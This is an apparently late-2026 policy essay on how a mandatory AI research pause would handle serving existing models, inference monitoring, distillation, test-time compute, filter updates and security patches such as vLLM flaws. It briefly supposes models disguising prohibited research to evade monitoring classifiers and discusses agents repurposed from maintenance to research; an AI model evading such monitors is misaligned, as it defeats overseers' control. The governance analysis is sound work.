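On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Press accounts differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay to training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treated the release and the six-week delay as one measure.

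Anthropic's six-week pause applies to pre-training, according to a passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. In another passage, quoted by Johnson, he wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. These three restrictions had different reasons and did not necessarily last the same length of time.

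*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay did not change the availability of Anthropic's current models. The announcement did not stop post-training or updates to those models either. Lifland treats research as continuing during the delay. *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026), an automated digest of press reports, mentions that smaller internal research would continue and that Anthropic had introduced new versions of its Fable and Mythos models earlier in November.

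Post-training may have slowed, however, because Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It had already moved dozens in earlier months. Losing inference engineers could also slow work on serving, though the staff who moved to safeguards may protect released models.

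Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as AI research sped up, would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. That is several times the effect he expects from the six-week delay to pre-training. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that limiting the use of new models in research delays automation more than postponing one training run does.

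Amodei has said Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Only the company will judge whether it has made enough progress.

### Released models offline in June

The June directive stopped service to customers, which these later pauses left alone. The Next Web, in a timeline published on 16 June, says Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public, later released it, filed to go public and then "watched the White House shut it all down". Anthropic could go on developing new models, but it had to take released ones offline, and keeping released models available is what a maintenance exemption would protect.

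An order to shut off a deployed model is easy to enforce because anyone with an account can check whether the model still responds, while the public has no similar way to check for a training run. A government in a hurry might therefore find it easier to shut off a product than to stop research, even if it is more worried about the research.

After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. His administration had been willing to take models away from users but declined to slow the development of stronger ones.

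The withdrawal was temporary, and Anthropic was selling frontier models again by November. But it shows that a law protecting upkeep would need to bind governments as well as companies. An exemption for serving models gives businesses little assurance if an emergency order can remove any model at once.

### Whether a pause is cheap while revenue continues

Sceptics doubt that these pauses cost the companies much. Customers keep paying for the released model, and a pre-training run produces nothing to sell for months, so postponing one loses no sales at first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training some models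 and would now use its computing power to post-train them, which would make the delay part of the normal cycle.

OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had accepted costly delays to releases and to internal use, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

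The share price is weak evidence for the sceptics, because Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend before the announcement. Outsiders cannot answer the question about post-training, so it is more serious. Another commenter argued that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain by faking a pause, and a third expected that an insider would expose a fake pause. These are reasons to believe Anthropic, but a published breakdown of how it uses its computing power, like the one Larsen and Dean imagine, would be stronger evidence.

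The sceptics' argument is strongest for a short delay to pre-training. Pausing releases defers income immediately, and withdrawing released models ends the income from them. A delay to pre-training also becomes expensive if it lasts long enough for rivals to offer something better. According to a report on a possible pause mechanism, summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. The report therefore proposes a joint, verified suspension across several countries.

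A mandatory pause could therefore cost a company less revenue than a voluntary one of the same length, since no competitor would have a newer model to sell. This would make companies more willing to comply. A mandatory pause would also leave companies competing only on service, price and whatever improvements to released models the rules allowed, which would give them a strong incentive to push repairs and updates as far as they could.

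### From a few weeks to a mandatory pause

OpenAI stopped most work with its strongest models while ChatGPT kept running, so a company can separate research from service for at least several days. A regulator would need the same separation. The pause is much weaker evidence about upkeep over a longer period. A released model can usually go two weeks without retraining, and its developer can put off many bug fixes for that long. Over a year, users would find new faults and new ways around the filters, and the developer would have to either leave them or change the weights. None of the voluntary pauses lasted long enough to force that choice.

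The two companies also had little reason to label research as maintenance, because each had set the scope of its own pause and could end it at any time. A legal ban would immediately give companies an incentive to do so.

The conditions for restarting would differ too. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work mainly to improve security, monitoring and alignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the company's second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement suits a halt that a company can end by meeting a standard. A pause intended to keep AI from becoming more capable could not end just because engineers had fixed a DNS filter. OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, and its models would keep improving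 between halts.

The public learned about OpenAI's September pause late. The company stopped the affected run on 20 September and announced the wider halt five days later. It did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, three weeks after the date it gives for the end of the pause. Inspectors enforcing a mandatory pause would need to know the same day whether a run had stopped or restarted, and to be able to check without relying on the company's word.

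## Serving existing models

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 left ChatGPT running, and the draft treaty and the bills in Congress would also mostly leave existing services alone. The case for exempting these services from a research pause rests on three claims. The first, that switching them off would harm the people who depend on them, holds up well. The second, that the models are not dangerous enough to justify that harm, was reasonable in 2025 but looks doubtful now. The third, that running a model does not make it more capable, is true of the model's weights, but running a model can help its developer do more with it.

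### Which inference counts as serving

Serving means running inference for users, including a company's own researchers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a company can run the same model differently for its staff than for its customers. Customers get a version trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters and usage limits, while employees often get a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The company may also let the internal version read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. If an exemption allowed inference on existing models without further conditions, it would let a developer use thousands of copies to help design its next model.

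A usable exemption would therefore have to specify which weights, which users and what kind of access it covers. It might cover only weights that customers could already use when the pause began, only users outside the company, and only roughly the tools and settings that the product already offered.

An exemption for serving existing models could use the definition of deployment in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. The bill defines deploying a model as releasing it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper criticise this definition because it lets internal systems escape oversight. That narrowness would help in an exemption, since only outside use would be exempt from the pause.

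That boundary would be harder to enforce than to write. Customers, journalists and rivals can see how a public product behaves, but they cannot see how a developer uses its models internally. By January 2026 California and New York had laws requiring large developers to summarise their internal use every quarter, though Kwon and Casper point out that neither law provides for independent verification.

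Outside customers can also do AI research. In *AI #181*, thezvi relays the researcher John Wentworth's report that Claude has begun to speed up work on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents reason and pursue goals. This is one person's impression, and the work is not about building stronger models. But a customer trying to build them could use the same service, so a boundary between internal and outside use only partly separates research from everyday use.

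### What happens when models go away

More than a billion people use AI, and nobody has switched all of it off at once, so the evidence on how much harm that would do comes from partial interruptions. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from its privacy regulator, and some users there turned to VPNs, which disguise a user's location. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some users evidently depended on a particular model and did not accept a newer one as a substitute.

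These cases probably understate how disruptive a general shutdown would be. People who lose one service can usually switch to another, as they could when the June 2026 directive took Anthropic's models offline. A pause that stopped serving everywhere would remove those alternatives. Businesses have also built far more on AI models since 2023, and a company that has rebuilt its customer support around one can't rehire its old staff in a week.

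Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, argues that this dependence will keep growing. As AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become easier to see than the risks it prevents. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he argues that a pause that let existing models keep running would cost less and meet less political resistance. Scher and colleagues add that such a pause would give countries a reason to join a treaty, since members could keep using their AI chips under supervision.

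While services continue, people and firms come to rely on them more, and Barnett classes this dependence as difficult to reverse. If a government exempted serving at the start of a pause and later concluded that the models were dangerous, it would therefore face more opposition to a shutdown than it would have at first. Barnett gives no measurements to support this reasoning, but the reaction to the loss of GPT-4o fits it.

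### Are existing models still safe to leave running?

Scher and colleagues, who want a pause, judged the models of August 2025 safe enough to run. Their judgement carries some weight because they have no obvious motive to play down the danger. Scher explained the reasoning that month in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Banning large training runs while allowing inference and small experiments works until somebody trains a dangerous model, after which governments have to draw the line elsewhere.

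*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, would still allow inference on existing models because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. Barnett's definition covers any model that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop a system that could, or be modified to do either. Governments would have to monitor inference on any model that did meet the definition.

As of late 2026, it is hard to rule out that some released model meets the definition. Released models now produce new algorithms, and Anthropic's staff estimate that AI has multiplied their output. Kwon and Casper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. The clause about modification widens the definition further, because a model that falls just short of automating research might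 be able to do it after modest retraining.

There are still reasons to doubt that running today's models amounts to dangerous research. In May 2026, people at Anthropic still chose most of the research problems. An estimate of personal output is also a poor measure of how fast the whole field moves, because researchers who write code faster may spend more time waiting for experiments to finish.

How much AI research could continue through inference during a pause depends on whether computing or ideas limit progress, and Scher notes that the public evidence does not settle this. If progress depends mainly on large experiments, a pause that bans them will hold back AI systems doing research, however many copies are running. If it depends mainly on ideas and code, unrestricted inference would let much of the research continue. Most AI research now needs both human experts and chips, but Scher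 expects that once AI systems can do the experts' part, "only compute is needed". An exemption for serving would then leave that compute available to anyone allowed to run the model.

Waiting for proof that a model has become dangerous would be risky. Barnett argues that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI development without human help, and that governments may recognise the threshold only after a system has crossed it. By then a shutdown might not work, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a country has no way to prove to another that every copy is gone.

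The case for shutting down a service is weaker when the model's weights are already public, because law-abiding customers would lose access while anyone with a copy and a small set of chips could keep running the model. Closed models are different because the developer controls the chips they run on. Governments could let ordinary customers keep using these models while restricting what the developer itself does with them.

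### Monitoring what inference is for

Inspectors would first need to know that a data center was running models and not training them. Scher's talk describes two methods. One is to limit the speed of links between groups of perhaps 64 chips; the MIRI draft also contains a limit on link speeds. Better methods for training across slow connections would weaken this check. The other is to have the owner record what the chips did and let inspectors rerun a small sample of that work elsewhere. If the sample matches, the rest of the record is probably accurate.

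Both methods can show that the chips were doing inference, but inference used to answer a schoolchild's question looks much the same as inference used to design a training algorithm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier for governments to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

Scher examines two ways of doing the harder check. In the first, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) would scan every prompt, tool command and output and flag prohibited research. AI companies already use classifiers to catch users seeking help with weapons, so extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifier covered every chip would be much harder. Users, or the models themselves, could also disguise the research.

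False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose one request in 10,000 is prohibited research, and the classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 101 of every 10,000 requests, and 100 of those would be harmless. A service with a billion requests a day would produce about ten million flags daily. Many of the harmless ones would come from work that closely resembles frontier research, such as a student training a small model for coursework or a hospital engineer adjusting a model that reads X-rays. Inspectors could set a higher bar for flagging, but that would make it easier for researchers to avoid detection by splitting their work into small, ordinary-looking requests.

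The second approach would let chips run only approved models. This is appealing for a pause because the approved list could be the models customers were using when it began. But Scher wants to exclude models capable of restricted research, which would probably remove some of the most useful products, because a model that is very good at programming is usually good at programming machine-learning experiments too. Developers could try to train the skill out, or train the model to refuse such requests, but Scher considers the existing techniques unreliable. These techniques would also require retraining released models, which a pause would restrict.

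Chips would also need a way to verify which model they were running. The closest precedent Scher finds is digital rights management, the locks meant to prevent copying of films and music, which has a poor record. Both approaches would work only on monitored chips. A few unmonitored chips are enough to run a strong model, so Barnett concludes that governments would have to supervise even small clusters and that containing dangerous capabilities this way might be prohibitively difficult.

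Scher ranks automated inference monitoring among the best ways of watching declared organisations. At a few large developers, where the main concern is the company's own research teams, there are fewer users to monitor and violations make up a much higher share of the activity. Monitoring everyone would mean reading the private conversations of a large part of the world's population to find a rare offence.

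### How running a model helps to build a better one

Running a model does not change its weights, so answering questions does not by itself improve the model. But a developer can collect the answers during a pause and use them as training data afterwards.

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing software bugs. The model writes sixteen attempted fixes for one bug, which is ordinary inference. A program tests and scores each attempt, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the best one more likely. Adjusting the weights on an attempt takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Inference therefore accounts for about 84% of the computing if the developer trains only on the best attempt (16 units out of 19), and 25% if the developer trains on all sixteen (16 out of 64).

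Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept working on customer products when it halted its largest reinforcement learning runs in August. A similar legal pause would stop a developer from changing a model's weights, but the developer could still generate, score and store attempts, then train on them when the pause ended. A cap on the size of training runs might not count the compute used to generate those attempts. In the example with one chosen attempt, a run that used 10²² FLOP to change the weights could draw on more than 5 × 10²² FLOP of earlier inference. Reinforcement learning generally works best on attempts by the current version of a model, so stored attempts lose value as the model changes, and they would give a developer a head start but not a finished product.

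A released model can also be used for distillation, in which it writes training data for another model that learns to imitate its answers. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can match or exceed its capabilities with as little as a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation does not require a large laboratory. A team of six made Orca, a 2023 model trained on explanations written by GPT-4.

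Inspectors could respond by limiting how much AI-written text a developer may train on, which models may write it and which subjects it may cover. Scher suggests all three limits, enforced with software that detects AI-written text. The developer would also have to prove what data it trained a model on, and the methods for doing so need more research. Even if the limits worked, they would apply only to training on AI-written text, not to producing it. A company could spend a year-long pause having its best model write textbooks, worked solutions and practice problems for its successor.

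Ordinary customers supply a third kind of material, and they pay for the inference that produces it. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and users rated one in 200, its developer would collect 500,000 rated answers a day, or about 180 million a year. Coding products yield better data than ratings. When an agent changes a program, the program's tests pass or fail, and the customer keeps or discards the change. The resulting record contains an attempt at a real problem and a score for it, which is the kind of data used in reinforcement learning.

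A pause could forbid developers to train on prompts and outputs recorded while it lasted, or require them to delete these records after a few weeks. But inspectors need the records to see what inference is used for, and safety teams need them to find misuse. A government that required full records to enforce the pause would make companies accumulate the data most useful to them when it ended. Storing the records where developers' training teams could not reach them would reduce this conflict, though someone would have to check that the teams had no access.

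### Letting a model think for longer

Some improvements in a model's performance need no further training. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the developer or the user can often decide how much. A system can also generate many answers and keep the best. For example, if a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and a program can check the answer, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

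The trick depends on a reliable way to check the output, which does not exist for a poem or a business strategy. It often exists in mathematics and programming, and in much of AI research, where an experiment shows whether a new method lowers a model's error rate.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing on each request usually gives the same performance as about 100 times more training. For most tasks, performance then levels off. In mathematics and programming it keeps improving, and using 100,000 to a million times more computing on each request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. The data come from models of 2022 to 2024 and predate most models trained specifically to use long reasoning, so the rates for current models may differ.

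On those figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for a new model, could perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ if its developer used up to 1,000 times more compute on each answer. A limit on training alone would not restrict this. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore recommend counting unusually heavy inference towards the training total, so that the regulator would treat the smaller model as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

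That would be awkward to enforce, because a training total is fixed once training ends, whereas a developer can change the amount of computing per answer at any time and set it differently for each customer. A pause could instead freeze that amount, so that no product used more computing on a request than it did on the first day. But a customer could get much the same effect by asking the question 100 times and checking the answers, and a usage cap strict enough to prevent that would also block a lot of ordinary work.

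Cost provides some protection. Few people would pay 1,000 times more for a better email, and Pistillo and Villalobos think the expense may keep developers from using the method to avoid regulation. Research is the exception, because a single good algorithm can be worth more than a very large computing bill. Barnett argues that dangerous amounts of reasoning may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. If so, the greatest danger comes from the developers themselves, who have the clusters and can run as much reasoning as they like on their own problems.

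### When a faster server is also a faster laboratory

Making a model cheaper to serve improves the product for all its users, even though its answers don't get better. One common method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next several words and has the large model check them together, which takes less time than producing them one by one. The large model's weights don't change, although someone may have to train the small one. Another method stores the processed form of a long document so the system doesn't have to process it again for each question.

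The software that serves models also generates attempts for reinforcement learning, writes synthetic training data and runs AI researchers. In the example with sixteen attempts and one chosen for training, an engineer who had never worked on training could cut the total computing from 19 units to 11, or by 42%, by halving the computing needed for generation.

OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity in September 2026 shows why companies want these savings. Demand had surged after the release of its model Astra, and OpenAI closed its $200 Pro plan to new subscribers. The plan allows 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan, and OpenAI's head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, said it put the most strain on the company's systems. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Astra can use up a customer's allowance faster than the model before it. OpenAI also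 ran short in November 2023, when it stopped sign-ups for the Plus plan. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025, but demand still caught up.

A chip can't serve customers and run an experiment at the same time, so a company that is short of chips has to choose between the two. OpenAI chose to turn customers away, at least for a time. Siddiqui reports that the company had already paused some internal training runs, so it ran short even with part of its research stopped. It isn't clear whether the chips from those runs were used for customers, used for other research or left idle, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions about the sign-up pause.

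A full research pause would free far more computing than OpenAI's partial one. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company uses 64% of its computing for research and 19% for serving, so moving all the research computing to customers would more than quadruple serving capacity. If demand grew as fast as OpenAI's capacity did from 2023 to 2025, it would use up the added capacity in about sixteen months. The strongest practical reason for efficiency work is that users are waiting for capacity, so the case for it would be weaker early in a pause than it is today. It would strengthen again in a long pause, particularly if the rules also held back the production of new chips.

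The effect of faster serving on research depends on how the saved chips are used. Larsen and Dean aim for a division with 51% of computing on serving and 20% on research. If engineers then made inference twice as fast, serving customers would need only about half of its share. If the company could give the rest to research, and its research consisted entirely of inference, the research effort would grow to about four and a half times its original level, because it would have more than twice as many chips and each would do twice as much. If the rules kept research at 20% of computing, the research effort would still double. Only a limit on output, such as the amount of text that internal AI researchers may generate, would hold it steady. Real gains would be smaller, since faster serving does not speed up experiments that train models.

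A limit on internal output would let engineers improve the service without a matching rise in research. Inspectors would only have to count the output that the company's own teams used, instead of judging each improvement. The limit would not cover research that a company moved to an outside contractor with a customer account.

Proposals that treat inference as the safe place to put spare resources need a limit of this kind. The Institute for Progress, for example, would direct talent as well as computing towards inference, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*. Moving chips from research to customers slows research, but moving talented engineers too would probably make inference more efficient, and any AI research that continued would then get more from each chip.

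Banning efficiency work would avoid the problem, but it would raise prices, waste electricity and leave less computing for monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents uses about a fifth as much computing as the inference it covers. If engineers cut the computing needed for both by about 17%, the company could monitor every request without buying more chips or diverting any from customers.

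## Security patches and bug fixes

A company that keeps serving a model through a pause also has to keep repairing it. Most repairs don't change the model's weights, so limits on training would hardly affect them. The repairs could still cause trouble for a pause, because some raise a model's measured performance and because AI systems now write much of the code.

A security patch restores a limit on what outsiders can do. Ordinary customers should notice nothing, since their requests still get the same answers. Customers may notice a bug fix, but it only restores a function the company had already promised them. An upgrade adds something new, such as a longer memory or correct answers to a kind of question the model has always got wrong. Engineers often ship all three in one new version.

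### Flaws in the serving software

vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models, and the software company Red Hat builds it into several products. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database from February 2026, an attacker could take control of a vLLM server by sending it images. The first step was to send a broken image, which made vLLM return an error message containing an address in the server's memory. Servers normally keep data at random addresses so that intruders cannot find it, but this leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then use a second flaw, in software that decodes JPEG2000 images, to overwrite memory and run any program on the server.

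A model's weights must be on the servers that run it, so an intruder could try to copy them as well as read customers' requests. During a pause, stolen weights could reach people who do not intend to obey it.

vLLM's developers closed the flaw in version 0.14.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it critical and offers no adequate workaround, so a company that could not install the patch had no good way to protect itself while it kept serving images. Red Hat was still adding advisories for its own products at the end of June, almost five months after the flaw became public. That month brought another way in. In NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), the fault is a security check that Python, vLLM's programming language, skips when it runs in an optimised mode. Anyone could publish a malicious model on Hugging Face and run their own code on a server that loaded it in that mode.

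Intruders have used flaws of this kind. On 8 November 2026, somebody broke into an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models, through a flaw in SGLang, another open-source serving program. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder moved on to an internal system and downloaded the account details of about 100 users and data, including chat histories, from 18 customer agents. The intruder could also have watched requests passing through the server that day, including ones customers had sent in confidential mode.

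Nobody drafting a pause would want to block patches for such flaws, but the patches arrive with other changes. The release notes in *pypi vllm 0.15.1* describe a "patch release" with security fixes, support for a new model, Step-3.5-Flash, and a repair that cut one start-up step for a large Llama model from about 88 seconds to 22. A later version, vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, combines 584 changes from 270 contributors, including a major effort to run the model Kimi-K3 faster. An operator who installs a version like that for its security fixes also gets the speed-up.

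Developers can backport a security fix, which means copying it into an older version without the other changes. Software companies often do this for customers who dislike change. The extra work grows as the old version falls further behind the new one, so it would keep growing during a long pause. Volunteers on an open project may not want to do it, but the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It could force them to. It bars governments from sharing banned research, including by publishing it, and obliges them to stop anyone in their territory from sharing it. If the treaty's officials classed a serving speed-up as banned, vLLM's contributors would have to remove it before they could release the security fix that came with it.

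### Errors in the numerical code

In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse although its weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the simplest, a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same one.

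The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to characters that should almost never appear, so English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors.

The third bug was in the arithmetic. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each next token, and the server discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. Claude's servers calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, which are quick to handle but imprecise. For example, 0.4002 and 0.4006 both become roughly 0.4004. The compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some later steps to 32-bit numbers because the TPUs handle those faster. Different steps could then give different tokens the highest probability,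 and the server sometimes discarded the most likely one before picking.

Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. In late August 2025 engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For some combinations of model and workload, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before the shortcut and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

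Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different chips. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also notes the difficulty of running one model on three kinds of hardware. The company's privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. A pause that made developers delete customers' records quickly, so that nobody could train on them, would make such bugs even harder to trace.

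### Which baseline counts

Each of these fixes made Claude perform better than it had the day before. Suppose Sonnet 4 solved 60% of a set of tasks on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. Its overall score in the worst hour would have been 58.4%, and correcting the routing would have raised it by 1.6 points. So a rule against capability gains has to specify what a model's score is compared with.

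One possible legal standard for patches is the model as it last ran before the pause. Officials could measure it on the first day and compare later versions with it. But if a pause had begun on 31 August 2025, when a bug was sending some Claude requests to the wrong servers, the standard would have included that bug, and Anthropic would have needed permission to fix it.

The other possible baseline is the model as its developer designed it. This baseline would allow all three of Anthropic's fixes, but it would also allow far more, because the developer decides what the design was. For example, it would allow the coding agent's formatting repair despite the large capability gain. Developers never intend a model to give wrong answers, so almost any improvement could pass as a repair.

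A baseline between these would be the best performance that the released product had been shown to reach before the pause. Officials would then allow the routing fix, because Sonnet 4 had run properly in July, but not the formatting fix, because the agent had never worked that well. The arithmetic bug is a harder case. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and did more of the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers, which slightly reduced efficiency. The result may be slightly more accurate than anything the company had served before, so officials would have to tolerate small gains.

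They would also need good measurements, and the history of Claude Code in early 2026 suggests these are hard to get. Anthropic made three changes to the product in March and April that customers experienced as a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the last change as an instruction telling Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to use no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After users complained, engineers ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop that went away when the instruction was deleted on 20 April.

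Another of the three changes was a deliberate trade-off, so its reversal is harder to call a bug fix. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users preferred better answers, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The default is now high for most models and "xhigh" for the newer Opus 4.7. If a pause had started in mid-March, a rule that compared updates with the product on the first day would have locked in the medium setting, while a rule that compared them with its best earlier performance would have allowed a return to high. The move to "xhigh" looks more like an upgrade, although customers could change the setting themselves.

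Scher proposes that outside evaluators test models during a halt for unexplained capability gains, which would suggest forbidden research or training. These tests would regularly flag bug fixes too. Scher accepts that test results can only justify further investigation, so a company could respond well with a dated record of the bug, the fix, and the scores before and after it. A company that first noticed the bug while fixing it would have only the later score.

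### Filters that block misuse

The filters that stop dangerous requests and answers run separately from the model, so developers can change them without touching its weights. Developers have to update the filters often because users keep finding ways around them, for example by putting a request in code or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

Filters usually contain small trained models. To update a filter, a developer collects the harmful requests that got through, adds harmless requests that resemble them, retrains the filter on both, and checks how often it blocks ordinary users' requests. The MIRI draft would count this as training, but it should take far less than the 10²² FLOP at which the draft starts to require approval.

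Updating a filter can make a product seem more or less capable even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 40 of every 1,000 harmless chemistry questions and an improved version blocks only 5. If the model correctly answers 80% of the questions that reach it, the product's score rises from 76.8% to 79.6%. This gain shouldn't worry anyone. But if the filter also enforced the pause by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, loosening it would restore an ability that the pause was meant to withhold. A company could describe either change as a reduction in false alarms. Officials could reasonably let developers tighten filters freely and ask for evidence only when an update allows requests that the old filter would have blocked.

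### Why patches cannot wait

AI systems kept finding flaws in widely used software during the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes two examples. AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language behind many of the world's websites, and officials urged everyone to update. In November, a security startup used AI to help find a bug in Java. Oracle, which owns Java, then released an update, and US cyber authorities urged organisations to install it.

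Publishing a patch can increase the danger for anyone who has not installed it. Google warned in November that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, and then exploit that flaw. If the program is open source, as vLLM is, they can read the change directly. One version of the treaty allows 30 days for reviewing a training run. If a pause applied the same review period to software patches, operators would be exposed for a month to a flaw that attackers already understood. None of the proposals explicitly requires patches to be reviewed, but a rule requiring approval for any change to a deployed AI system would include them.

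Patching in a hurry can cause outages. On 17 November an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified messages went down. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the rush to fix PHP, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft also had outages that month, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, so a slow rollout can also cause an outage.

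The evidence that rushed patches cause outages is weaker than the evidence that delayed patches lead to attacks. This favours letting operators install urgent patches immediately during a pause and reviewing them afterwards.

### Who may write the patch

At the leading AI companies, AI systems now usually write these patches. If officials read a ban on AI-driven work literally, it would immediately stop AI systems from writing them.

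The literal reading has the advantage that inspectors could enforce it by switching off the coding agents, without having to judge what any piece of code was for. People wrote almost all of Anthropic's code until early 2025, and the company served its customers well. A pause would also free many skilled people from research. Anthropic's products kept running when it reassigned product engineers in the summer of 2026, so a company with idle researchers could probably do much of its maintenance by hand.

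However, the amount of maintenance has grown along with the tools. Criminals would not observe a pause, so attackers would keep using AI to find flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. That is a reason to involve human engineers, but taking AI away from defenders would widen the gap. Human engineers would also inherit a large amount of code that none of them had written and few had read closely, and there would be more of it the later a pause began.

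Under a loose reading, AI systems could do any work described as maintenance. A company could then keep thousands of agents working on repairs and switch them to research by changing their instructions, perhaps for a few hours at night. An agent that repairs serving software needs to read the company's code, change it, and run tests on the company's chips, and an agent that does AI research needs much the same access.

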